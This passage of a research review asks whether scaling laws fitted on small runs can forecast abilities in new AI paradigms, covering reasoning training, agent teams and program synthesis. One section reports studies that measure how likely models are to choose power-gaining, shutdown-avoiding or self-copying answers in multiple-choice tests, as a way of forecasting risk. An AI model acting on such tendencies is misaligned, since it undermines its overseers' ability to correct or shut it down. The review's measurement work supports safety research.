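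AI systems can't yet predict results well enough to replace those repeated runs. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five leading language models to predict how 269 changes would affect the results of small machine-learning projects. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of them, but its predictions captured only about half of the variation in the outcomes. Every model underestimated the large effects, which are the most likely to overturn a scaling forecast. When a change improved the result by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2.

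### Settings that carry over from small models to large ones

Many crossovers come from hyperparameters that suit small models but not large ones. A developer can't try many learning rates on a model it can afford to train only once, so it needs a rule for choosing one from small runs. Such rules exist for transformers. The best known, μTransfer, sets up the network so that the best learning rate for a narrow model, rescaled by a known formula, also works for a much wider one.

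In Xiao's experiments, one series of models used a constant learning rate and another used a rate inversely proportional to the model's width. The two did almost equally well up to a width of 1,024, so the small runs gave no reason to prefer the second rule. At larger widths, the constant rate fell further and further behind.

Even an established rule can fail outside the conditions it was made for. In another of Xiao's comparisons, a recipe based on μTransfer led among small models but fell behind among large ones, probably because the method assumes a fixed amount of training text, whereas developers normally give larger models more. Developers have had years to find such problems in transformers. In a new paradigm, they would not know which settings need to change with scale, or how.

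Zheng and colleagues had to find these rules for their game-playing agents from scratch. At 10^17 FLOP, the predicted settings scored within about 2% of the best they found. But the rules differed between the two games. The best batch size (how much experience the agent processes before each update) grew as compute to the power 0.39 in StarPilot and 0.26 in Craftax. The best learning rate hardly changed with compute, although researchers usually expect it to fall.

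The search also took a lot of compute. With 196 combinations and five repeats of each, the runs at 10^17 FLOP alone would have used about 10^20 FLOP per game. That is ten times the compute of a single run at 10^19 FLOP, the largest scale to be predicted. Each small run uses little compute, but a new paradigm may need so many of them that only a well-funded laboratory could make a reliable forecast.

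### From a predicted score to an ability

Forecasters still have to turn a predicted loss or Elo rating into a predicted ability. For language models, they often predict loss from compute, then use that loss to predict accuracy on a test.

The second step is much less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study. Task performance plotted against a simple transformation of the loss closely fit a straight line for only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a trend, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

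The relationship also depended on details of the experiment. On one question-answering test, the ranking of two training datasets reversed when the researchers measured loss on code instead of web text. On another test, scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in a second, which used a different number of answer choices. For a paradigm with an unfamiliar kind of loss, researchers would not know which of these details mattered.

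Krajewski and colleagues replied that accuracy is predictable if one skips the loss and fits it to compute directly. Their law is

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy after a correction for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are numbers to fit for each test. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy on 12 common tests at up to 6.7 times the compute used in the fit. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. They found that going through the loss adds its own errors to the forecast.

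However, they used only runs that scored at least five points above chance. Their own formula implies that this leaves out the range that matters most for early warning. In an invented example, α = 0.3 and a model scores 10%.

| Compute relative to that model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.01% |
| 1/10 | 1% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | 56% |

The curve is smooth, but on a test with 1,000 problems the smallest model would usually get none right, which leaves nothing to fit a curve to. The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Accuracy can be predictable once a system has some of an ability, even if it couldn't be used to forecast that ability beforehand.

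The Delphi models' loss followed the forecast closely, but they solved almost none of the GSM8K problems until training compute reached about 10^22 FLOP. A standard curve fitted to the accuracy of models up to 10^20 FLOP predicted that the 10^23 FLOP model would solve about 13% of the problems, but it solved 25.9%. Including the models up to 10^22 FLOP improved the forecast by only one percentage point.

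*Hinted Scaling Laws* offers a way round this. The researchers make a test easier by degrees, for example by revealing part of a worked solution, until weak models can solve some of it. Apart from its upper and lower limits, their formula makes accuracy an S-shaped function of

β_1·log10(C) + β_2·H + β_3

where H is the amount of help and the β terms are numbers to fit. One unit of help therefore does as much good as multiplying compute by 10^(β_2/β_1). Once the researchers have fitted this exchange rate on small models, they set H to zero and read off the accuracy of a large model without help.

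With this method, Delphi models of up to 10^20 FLOP were enough to predict the 25.9% to within 3 points. Across all the model families and tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. The forecasts were made after the results were known. For Delphi, they also depended on training each small model several times; with one run at each budget, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

This best result also required a teacher, a stronger language model that could see the solution and influenced the weaker model's choice of each token. Written hints alone help only a system that can use them. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP never scored above 12% with hints that revealed the solution from the beginning, even when they could see all of it. A new paradigm would have no stronger model of its own kind to act as teacher, and a system that doesn't read text could not use a written solution.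 For agents, the group suggests replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the agent finish it. That could work in many paradigms, but only for dangerous tasks that somebody has already completed and recorded.

### Learning the link from earlier models

When a developer's small models can't do a task at all, the developer can use the relationship between loss and ability found in other models. Delphi's developers did this for GSM8K. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a more general version, in which a neural network learns from the training histories of many open models to predict how accuracy will change as training continues. Its average error on 66 tests was about 2 percentage points, and it also worked on model families and architectures that were not in its training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also uses existing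 models, but estimates the best performance attainable with a given amount of compute instead of the average.

These methods work because a new language model resembles earlier ones. Tay and colleagues found that the relationship between pretraining loss and performance after fine-tuning can differ between architectures, even when they are trained on the same text. Their base-sized transformer and their largest lightweight-convolution model, which combines nearby tokens instead of using attention, both reached a pretraining loss of 1.75. After fine-tuning, the transformer scored 74.0 on SuperGLUE and the convolutional model 64.1. Tay and colleagues suggest that convolutions are poorly suited to comparing separate passages, which many of these tests require. A forecast based on the transformer's results would have overestimated the convolutional model's score by about ten points. If a new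 paradigm were better suited than transformers to some dangerous task, the same kind of forecast would underestimate its ability at that task.

Scale also improves some abilities faster than others. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) found that scale had uneven effects across areas of knowledge, varieties of English and risky AI behaviours in models trained on 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. A developer would therefore need to work out separately how each dangerous ability improves with scale. In a new paradigm, the developer could learn this only from systems that already had some of the ability or could show it with help. The first reliable forecast of an ability might then come only shortly before the ability appears.

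### Forecasting rare harmful outputs

One kind of risk forecast avoids much of this difficulty because it extrapolates over the number of queries a system receives, not over its size. A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before release. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a deployed model may receive billions a day. A harmful response that never appears in testing may therefore still appear in use.

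Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each query is to produce a harmful response, even if it usually gets a refusal. They then look at how the probability for the worst query rises as they test more queries. If p_n is the probability expected for the worst of n queries, their law is

−ln p_n = K/n^s

where K and s are numbers to fit. This has the same form as Krajewski's law for accuracy, with the number of queries in place of compute. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The law then predicts about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A developer could foresee the problem without having seen a single harmful response.

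The group tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the law to the ten riskiest queries in each small sample. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider set of sample sizes, 72% were that close. Forecasts in this wider set were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution. Even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, a forecast may be enough to decide whether a model needs more safeguards before release.

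They also gave a model up to 100,000 sets of instructions, such as acting as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. The error was 0.14 against 0.18 on questions where no instructions in the small sample had made the harmful choice more likely than not. These are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it would do in a real situation.

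The law doesn't depend on how developers trained the model, so it could carry over to a new paradigm more easily than a law for loss. To use it, researchers need a system they can query many times and a quick way to measure small probabilities. Language models make the measurement easy because they calculate the probability of any given response. Without that calculation, researchers have to collect many responses to each query, and Jones and colleagues needed 100 to 500 for each of 10,000 queries. An agent that works on one task for weeks would be much harder to test this way.

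The forecast also assumes that later queries resemble those in the test. The group did not study attackers who change their approach after seeing what fails, or users who put the system to new purposes. The group's largest extrapolation was a factor of 1,000, far short of the step from a test to billions of queries. Most importantly for a new paradigm, the method works only on a model that already exists. If developers train a larger one with new abilities, they have to measure the probabilities again, so they can learn that a system is dangerous before they release it, but only after they have built it.

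## Paradigms built on top of large pretrained models

Researchers can't try some new methods until somebody has trained a large base model to predict text or other data. These methods add more training to the base model, or extra machinery such as tools or a team of cooperating copies. The main case so far is reasoning training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a language model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. If such a method does nothing for weak base models, researchers can't use cheap runs to measure how it scales. Even the smallest run that shows an effect needs an expensive base model, which they must either train themselves or borrow from somebody who has already paid for it.

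### Why reasoning training needs a capable base

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its first major reasoning model, describes a training method that samples 16 answers to each question and favors those that score above the group's average. If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing about solving the problem. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly gets at least one right answer in 81% of groups. That share falls to 15% with a 1% chance and to 1.6% with a 0.1% chance.

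DeepSeek first tried this on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves instead of reasoning better. Gains were substantial only with a 32-billion-parameter dense model and mixture-of-experts models of 230 and 671 billion. The largest model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

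A forecaster who had seen only the early experiments would have had two data points, both showing no effect. Training a 32-billion-parameter base model at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 20,000 times the smallest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' isoFLOP profiles. Developers now often train on much more text than that ratio calls for.

Small models can also learn to reason by imitating a stronger model's output, which is called distillation. DeepSeek trained several small models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, and compared one of them with a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning instead, for over 10,000 steps.

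| Base model | Added training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | distillation from R1 | 28.9% |
| 7 billion | distillation from R1 | 55.5% |
| 32 billion | distillation from R1 | 72.6% |
| 32 billion | reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| 671 billion | reinforcement learning | 77.9% |

The distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Experiments on distilled models take little compute, but a curve fitted to their results describes how well small models copy R1, which had to be trained first. Later experiments often depend on R1 too. Two of the training recipes that *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examines, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview and Open-RS3, apply reinforcement learning to the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. Open-RS3 used only 50 training steps, so it seems to show that reasoning training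 needs very little compute if one ignores that its starting model was distilled from R1.

The parameter threshold varies, apparently because the right pretraining data can make up for some lack of size. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics base model, and it reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. DeepSeek chose a base released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so that the base could not have learned from such a model's output. A group that started with this base would have found the effect with much less compute than DeepSeek used.

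Once a capable base model exists, the added stage can require little compute. Epoch AI's central estimate was that language models would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match their reasoning-trained successors, which most likely used less than 20% more training compute. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times and varied between tests, and part of the gain came from letting the models think for longer when answering. Even so, a forecast based on the base-model curve could badly underestimate how capable a developer's model would be a few months after the base was finished.

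### Varying the added training on one base

The simplest way to fit a curve is to keep one base model and vary only the amount of added training, as Khatri and colleagues did for their S-shaped curve. This requires pretraining only once, but the curve applies only to that base model. It can also fail to predict the effect of changing the training recipe. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of its main run, both the score and the length of the answers jumped. Extrapolating from the first 8,200 steps could not have predicted this.

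If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do occasionally, a forecaster might be able to let the base model try each problem hundreds of times and measure the share it solves at least once. That share would be a ceiling on what this training could achieve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports this view. It found that base models given enough attempts solve as many problems as their reasoning-trained versions, or more. It also found that distillation can add reasoning patterns that the base model lacked.

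*What Outcome RL Buys* looked directly for new ideas in the solutions of RL-trained models. For problems that a trained model had solved and its base model had not, language models compared a solution from each. They judged that 46% of the trained models' solutions contained a step missing from the base model's solution, while 50% of the base models' solutions contained a step missing from the trained model's. Trained models therefore seemed no more likely to succeed through a new idea, though the language models knew which solution came from which model.

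The shortcut is less reliable than these results suggest, because a base model may show an ability only after far more attempts than anyone makes. On easy puzzles in the chess experiments described below, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred, but on hard ones it sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had almost never chosen. It also reinforced wrong moves. A forecaster trying to predict a dangerous ability would have to worry about rare successes like those correct moves.

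### Joint laws for pretraining and reinforcement learning

To forecast the result of reasoning training on a larger base, researchers have to vary the base as well. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did this with existing models. They ran reinforcement learning on the Qwen2.5 family, which has seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using over 50,000 mathematics problems. Their law for the share of test problems a model gets wrong, L, is

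log L = −k(N)·log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max/(1 + N_0/N)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, or alternatively the amount of training data, and N is the number of parameters. The slope k measures how efficiently a model learns. It rises with model size but levels off towards K_max, and the gains were already shrinking beyond 32 billion parameters.

They fitted the slope on models of up to 32 billion parameters and predicted it accurately for the 72-billion-parameter model. The same form also fitted the Llama 3 family. This is encouraging, but the predicted model was only 2.25 times larger than the largest in the fit. The law has no corresponding formula for E(N), which sets the level of the line, so the test mainly covered how fast a known base model would learn. Extrapolated far enough, the law also wrongly predicts that a model will solve every problem, as a power law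 did for Khatri and colleagues' run.

Even the 0.5-billion-parameter model gave usable data here, although DeepSeek's much larger models had failed. Much of the difference is probably due to the training problems, which Tan and colleagues filtered by difficulty and presented from easy to hard so that a weak model could earn some reward at the start. But a curve for easier problems may not carry over to other abilities. Training on mathematics barely improved programming and science scores, and larger models got worse at a set of logic puzzles.

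Tan and colleagues could not vary how much text their base models had been trained on. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, controlled this amount by training every model from scratch, which was feasible because their models only play chess. They represented each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. They trained the models first to predict moves in human games, then on examples of reasoning that consisted of possible continuations of a game, and finally by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move was correct.

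The group pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. For the joint law they ran reinforcement learning on four of these sizes, from 20 to 680 million, starting from copies with different amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations in all. Most runs were too short to reach a plateau, so they approximated the S-shaped curve by a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

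R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log10(C_RL) − 20)

R is the share of medium-hard puzzles that the model solves on one attempt, and C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. L is now the pretraining loss, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The first term, f(L), is the score after 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The second term adjusts it for more or less compute, with g giving the gain from each tenfold increase. The two functions are

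f(L) = a + b·e^(−cL)

g(N, T) = u + v·log10(T) + w·log10(N)

where the remaining letters are numbers to fit. A better-pretrained model therefore scores higher after the same reinforcement learning, and one that has seen more games also improves faster. With the published constants, lowering the pretraining loss from 0.60 to 0.50 raises f from 9% to 24%.

Using the law to forecast a model that has not been trained yet requires a predicted loss, so Shen and colleagues refitted the two-term formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to their chess models. This step adds error, because near a loss of 0.50, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes f by almost three percentage points. When they left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error in R was 0.010 with the measured loss and 0.019 with the predicted loss. For most runs, the forecasts that used predicted loss were worse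 than a flat line at the run's own average score. Shen and colleagues note that many runs were nearly flat, so the errors were small in absolute terms.

A harder test was to leave out every run of one model size, refit both the loss formula and the joint law, and predict the results of the omitted runs.

| Size left out (parameters) | Typical error in R |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.013 |
| 50 million | 0.016 |
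| 200 million | 0.017 |
| 680 million | 0.048 |

Only the last row shows a prediction from smaller models to a larger one, which is what a forecaster needs. The 50- and 200-million-parameter models lie between sizes that stayed in the fit, and the 20-million-parameter model is smaller than all of them. At 680 million parameters the error nearly tripled to about five percentage points, although the model was only 3.4 times the size of the next largest. Shen and colleagues also used their law to estimate results for models with 1 and 2 billion parameters, but they warn that errors there should be expected to be at least as large as at 680 million.

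They later checked the law on models with 32 and 410 million parameters, which were within the fitted range but had not been used in the fit. The predictions for the 32-million-parameter models were very accurate, but the two 410-million-parameter runs reached levels 0.02 and 0.03 higher than predicted and improved faster. Two runs don't establish a pattern, but the law underestimated both, which is the worse kind of error when forecasting danger.

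The straight line also doesn't show the ceiling, the level at which performance stops improving. Shen and colleagues could fit the full S-shaped curve only for their 20-million-parameter models, and they estimate that finding the ceiling for larger models would take about ten times more reinforcement-learning compute per run. The small models' ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, depending on how much pretraining they had received. A curve fitted to one weakly pretrained copy would have given a ceiling about a quarter of the best copy's, even though both had the same architecture and added training.

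These small models were usable because chess is narrow. A model with 20 million parameters can learn enough about legal and sensible moves to solve some puzzles, and software can check every move exactly. Pretraining used at most 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP per model, nearly 2,000 times less than the 32-billion-parameter example above. The models rarely solved puzzles in the hardest of the five groups, so the researchers left that group out of their scores.

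Chess therefore provides low-compute points on a scaling curve, but that curve can't be extended to language models. Shen and colleagues say their exponents are not quantitative predictions for language. But they found a similar pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and ran reinforcement learning on 14 saved copies. Copies with lower pretraining loss scored higher, and those with more pretraining improved faster. The experiment used only one model size, so it couldn't test whether results from small language models predict those from larger ones.

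### Small proxies for large-model reasoning

Another approach is to find a measurement on small models that tracks large models' reasoning, even if the small models can't reason well themselves. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, rBridge, in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*. A 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was so noisy that it trended downward as training continued. So they instead gave the small model a leading model's written reasoning and measured how well it predicted each token. They gave more weight to tokens the leading model had been confident about, since these tend to matter most to the argument, and less to formatting.

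They then related this score to the accuracy of larger models trained on the same amount of text. Across six tests, the average error was 1.4 percentage points for a 13-billion-parameter model and 1.5 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Using the small model's own accuracy as the predictor gave errors of 3.7 and 19.8 points.

However, these tests required large models that had already been trained. Koh and colleagues fitted the relation to some stages of a large model's training and predicted the others. In a more realistic test, they fitted it on one dataset and applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. Four of the five forecasts were within 1.5 points of the actual score, but the fifth, for a test of common sense, was 9.7 points too high.

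Applied to a new paradigm, rBridge would rely on the leading model's reasoning and on a trained large model to calibrate its predictions. It predicts how well a large model reasons after pretraining or ordinary fine-tuning, but has not been shown to predict what reinforcement learning adds. Other proxy studies use models smaller than those in which DeepSeek saw its first gains. For example, *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) tests how well small models rank 23 training datasets, but its largest target models have 1 billion parameters.

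*Proxy OPD* (2026) suggests that researchers can learn about the added stage from small models. The researchers trained proxy models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, then transferred the resulting changes to an 8-billion-parameter model. On an instruction-following test, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 30.6 to 45.1 with changes from the smaller proxy and to 56.3 with changes from the larger one. For programming, the smaller proxy worked better. The study transfers training and does not forecast scores, but it shows that a proxy's value can depend on its size and the task.

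### Agents, steps and teams

Developers also turn language models into agents by letting them use tools and work through a task in many steps, and some combine agents into teams. They may then scale up the number of agents, steps or tokens without further training. *xbench* (June 2025) described research on scaling laws for agents as relatively scarce.

DeepSeek's results on AIME show why the choice of quantity matters. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, got 9.3% with one answer and 13.4% with the most common of 64 answers. R1 got 79.8% with a single, much longer answer. Using more compute on each question helped a great deal once a model had been trained to use it in one continuous attempt. But somebody who plotted GPT-4o's score against the number of attempts would have seen a nearly flat curve, and could have concluded that more compute hardly helps.

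*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) is one of the broadest attempts to find a formula that predicts how well agent systems perform. The researchers tested 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, using models from three companies either alone or in four kinds of team. Their formula includes the model's general ability, how the agents coordinate, and features of the task. On configurations not used to fit it, the formula explained only 37% of the variation in performance, or 41% with a measure of ability tied more closely to the tasks. The clearest pattern was that more capable base models did better under every arrangement.

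Adding agents is often less useful than it sounds because copies of one model make similar mistakes. A standard formula from statistics shows how strong this effect can be. If the errors of n agents have a correlation of r with one another, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging

n/(1 + r·(n − 1))

independent ones. With r = 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent agents and a hundred are worth 4.8. No number of agents is worth more than five.

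*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a scaling law for effective team size. Researchers estimate the law's two parameters from a pilot with only a few agents, so the scaling-law method can again start from small experiments. If one parameter, β, is close to zero, effective team size has a hard ceiling, and if β is above zero, more agents continue to add independent evidence. But effective team size measures how independent the answers are, not whether the team can do a particular task. The law also concerns teams whose agents all answer the same question, so it may not apply to a team that divides up a long project.

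In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li (2026) studied copies of one model that worked in sequence, each passing its results to the next. Adding agents helped only if the model was capable enough, and the best number of agents depended on the task. Beyond that number, the added coordination made performance worse. A pilot with a weak model could therefore suggest that adding agents doesn't help, even if it would help with the next model.

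### Borrowing an open-weight base

The best counterargument is that outsiders don't have to pay for pretraining. Several companies publish their models' weights (the trained values of the parameters), so anyone with enough hardware can add a new training stage or build agents on top. Tan and colleagues got base models in seven sizes this way. The added stage can still be expensive, as it was in Khatri and colleagues' longest run, but it costs far less than also training a series of large base models.

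Open models can also catch up with closed ones quickly. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI introduced o1, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports AIME scores of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1. The lag could be longer for other methods or abilities, and this comparison leaves out any stronger models that companies had not released.

Open weights are less useful for fitting a joint law. Most developers publish only the finished model, so outsiders can compare a few sizes but can't measure how the result depends on the amount of pretraining. In chess, the amount of pretraining strongly affected the slope. A family may also include too few models. Epoch AI wanted to extend its estimate of the gain from reasoning training to Qwen and DeepSeek models, but did not have enough data points for a good scaling curve.

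Newer base models may also have learned from models trained with the method under study. DeepSeek-V3, for example, learned partly from an earlier version of R1, as Epoch AI notes, so using it as the baseline without reasoning training would understate how much that training adds to R1. An older base model avoids this problem but is further from the frontier.

The reply works best if the new method already has some effect on the available open models. If the method instead needs a base model slightly better than any of them, the leading companies could build a working system immediately, while outsiders could not start their first informative run until somebody published a base that good. Even then, outsiders would need capable base models in several sizes before they could fit a curve.

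## Program synthesis and neurosymbolic systems

Program synthesis is the search for a computer program that meets a specification, often a few example inputs with the outputs they should produce. A grammar defines which operations the program may use and how they combine. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or search. The term loosely covers AlphaZero, whose network guides a search through possible moves, and language models that write programs for other software to test. To forecast such systems, researchers would need a scaling law for how search improves with compute.

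### What to put on the axes

The vertical axis of a scaling plot for program synthesis is usually the share of tasks solved within a budget. The horizontal axis could be the number of programs tried, calls to a language model, tokens, dollars or processor time, and the choice can greatly change how efficient a method looks. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 runs in which language models repeatedly rewrote programs. A typical run of 100 steps produced about 100 programs but used 1.7 million input tokens and 535,000 output tokens. A search without a language model can test a million programs in minutes. A plot against programs tried would make the language model look extremely efficient, because it would leave out the compute used to train the model and to write each program. Counting all the FLOP would be fairer, but the same training serves every later search,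 so it is unclear how much of it to count toward one task.

*Presynthesis* (2026) proposes a "scaling law" in which the quantity scaled is how finely the search software distinguishes between partial programs. It predicts that finer distinctions will make search faster if there is enough compute to prepare them, but offers only preliminary data.

### Blind search and the length of solutions

The simplest method is to try every program, shortest first. With b choices at each step, there are b^n programs of length n, so the compute needed to find a solution grows exponentially with its length. *ReaComp* (2026) estimates that, for an average task in the easier half of one benchmark, trying every program at a billion a second would take about 10^17 years.

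How the solve rate grows depends on how long the solutions are. In the invented example below, there are b = 10 choices per step, so finding a solution of length n takes about 10^n programs. Solution lengths are spread evenly from 3 to 12 in one set of tasks and are all 9 in the other. In the last column, a learned guide rules out poor choices, leaving the equivalent of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 choices per step, with each number applying to a fifth of the tasks.

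| Programs tried | Lengths 3 to 12 | All length 9 | All length 9, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10^4 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 10^6 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 10^8 | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 10^10 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 10^12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first set of tasks gives a log-linear law that a forecaster could extrapolate from small budgets. The second set gives nothing to fit until the search reaches programs of length 9, when all the tasks are solved at once. The guide makes the second set's curve gradual because it helps with some tasks more than others, so they require different amounts of search.

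Power laws can arise in the same way. Suppose each step of a program offers b choices, and a share q^n of the tasks have solutions longer than n steps. The share still unsolved after trying C programs is then C^(−α), with α = ln(1/q)/ln b. For q = 0.8 and b = 10, α is about 0.10. A guide that cut the choices per step from 10 to 3 would raise α to about 0.20. A better guide can therefore change the exponent, as a better training recipe can.

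Length is not the only thing that matters, because some searches get partial credit along the way. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, studied searches that learn about a candidate only from its score. Silva defines the coupling width as the largest number of choices that must all change together before the score moves. In one family of problems with k unknown two-way choices and a coupling width of w, the best possible search needs on average

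1 + (k/w)·(2^w − 1)/2

attempts. With 20 choices, that is 11 attempts if each choice affects the score separately, 63 if they matter in groups of five, and about 524,000 if all 20 must be right at once. Silva's own solver, which looked for programs that generate number sequences, showed a sharp edge between quick finds and running out of time. A forecaster would need to know how much partial credit a dangerous task gives, and a history of failed attempts may not reveal it.

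### What a learned guide adds

*Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) measured the effect of a guide on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden transformation, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The grammar had 320 rules, so if any rule could fill any position, a million programs would not cover every combination of three rules.

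In one study, researchers asked a language model for a handful of programs per puzzle, most of them wrong, and used these to decide what a search should try first. A static guide gave priority to rules that were common in the suggested programs. The researchers' own context-aware guide also took into account where in a program each rule appeared. Each method was limited to a million programs or 300 seconds. Search without a guide solved 4 of 100 puzzles, search with the static guide solved 10 or 12 depending on the search algorithm, and search with the context-aware guide solved 40.

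A bad guide can make a search solve fewer tasks than it would with no guide. On 587 bit-manipulation tasks, blind search solved 302, but the static guide solved only 102 or 57 because rules missing from the suggestions took too much searching to reach. The context-aware guide, which still let the search use every rule, solved 350. Hinnerichs and colleagues plotted tasks solved against programs tried and compared the areas under the curves. They did not fit a formula to the curves or predict results for a larger budget.

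### Sampling laws

A language model can also serve as the whole search, if it writes many candidate programs and a test picks out the ones that work. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, kept improving up to a million samples per problem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, studied this more systematically, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. For most models and tasks it roughly followed

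ln c = a·k^b

where c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are negative numbers to fit. OpenAI had used this form for its GPT-4 coding forecast, with training compute in place of samples.

A model with 2 billion parameters solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had the same 0.02% chance of being solved per attempt, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them. The actual figure is far lower because a few problems account for most of the successes, and the model has almost no chance of solving many of the others.

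This mixture of difficulties also explains the smooth curves. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − s)^n, which falls exponentially with n. Averaged over problems whose s is evenly distributed between 0 and 1, that chance is 1/(n + 1), which is close to a power law. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the general case, in which the share of problems left unsolved falls as n^(−α). Halving that share takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples, or 16 times as many when α = 0.25. Real coverage is lower when the samples resemble one another, and more sampling does not help with problems the model cannot solve at all. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) derives a similar power law from a model of memorisation, and it agreed with experiments on a small generative system.

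These laws are weaker evidence for forecasting than they look. Brown and colleagues fitted the formula to each whole curve, so a close match does not show that the first 100 samples would have predicted the result of 10,000. The fit was poor for one model on formal mathematical proofs. None of the eight Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, solved any of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts, so there was no curve to extrapolate.

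Coverage also overstates performance when nobody can check the answers. On a set of mathematics problems, raising the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 increased one model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. Among methods that had to choose an answer without a checker, the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### ARC, evolutionary search and formal proofs

Sampling was an early success on ARC. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a Redwood Research system that reached 50% on the original puzzles by having GPT-4o write many programs. Later systems added refinement loops, which test a candidate, feed back what went wrong and try again. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call these loops the defining theme of their 2025 contest.

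The table compares five systems on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, continues training its network on each puzzle's examples. The company Poetiq built the refinement loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The purely symbolic system comes from Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The ensemble, which combines programs from three companies' models, comes from the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

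| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic search, no neural network | 13.3% | $0.000035 |
| NVARC | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with refinement loop | 54% | $31 |
| Three-model ensemble | 72.9% | $38.90 |

From one row to the next, the gain per tenfold increase in cost ranges from about 3 points to about 190. This is partly because the systems were not all tested on the same puzzles, but mostly because each row is a different method, so joining the rows would not give a scaling curve. Combining methods also helped. When Case and Danger joined their symbolic system to NVARC, the combined system scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard.

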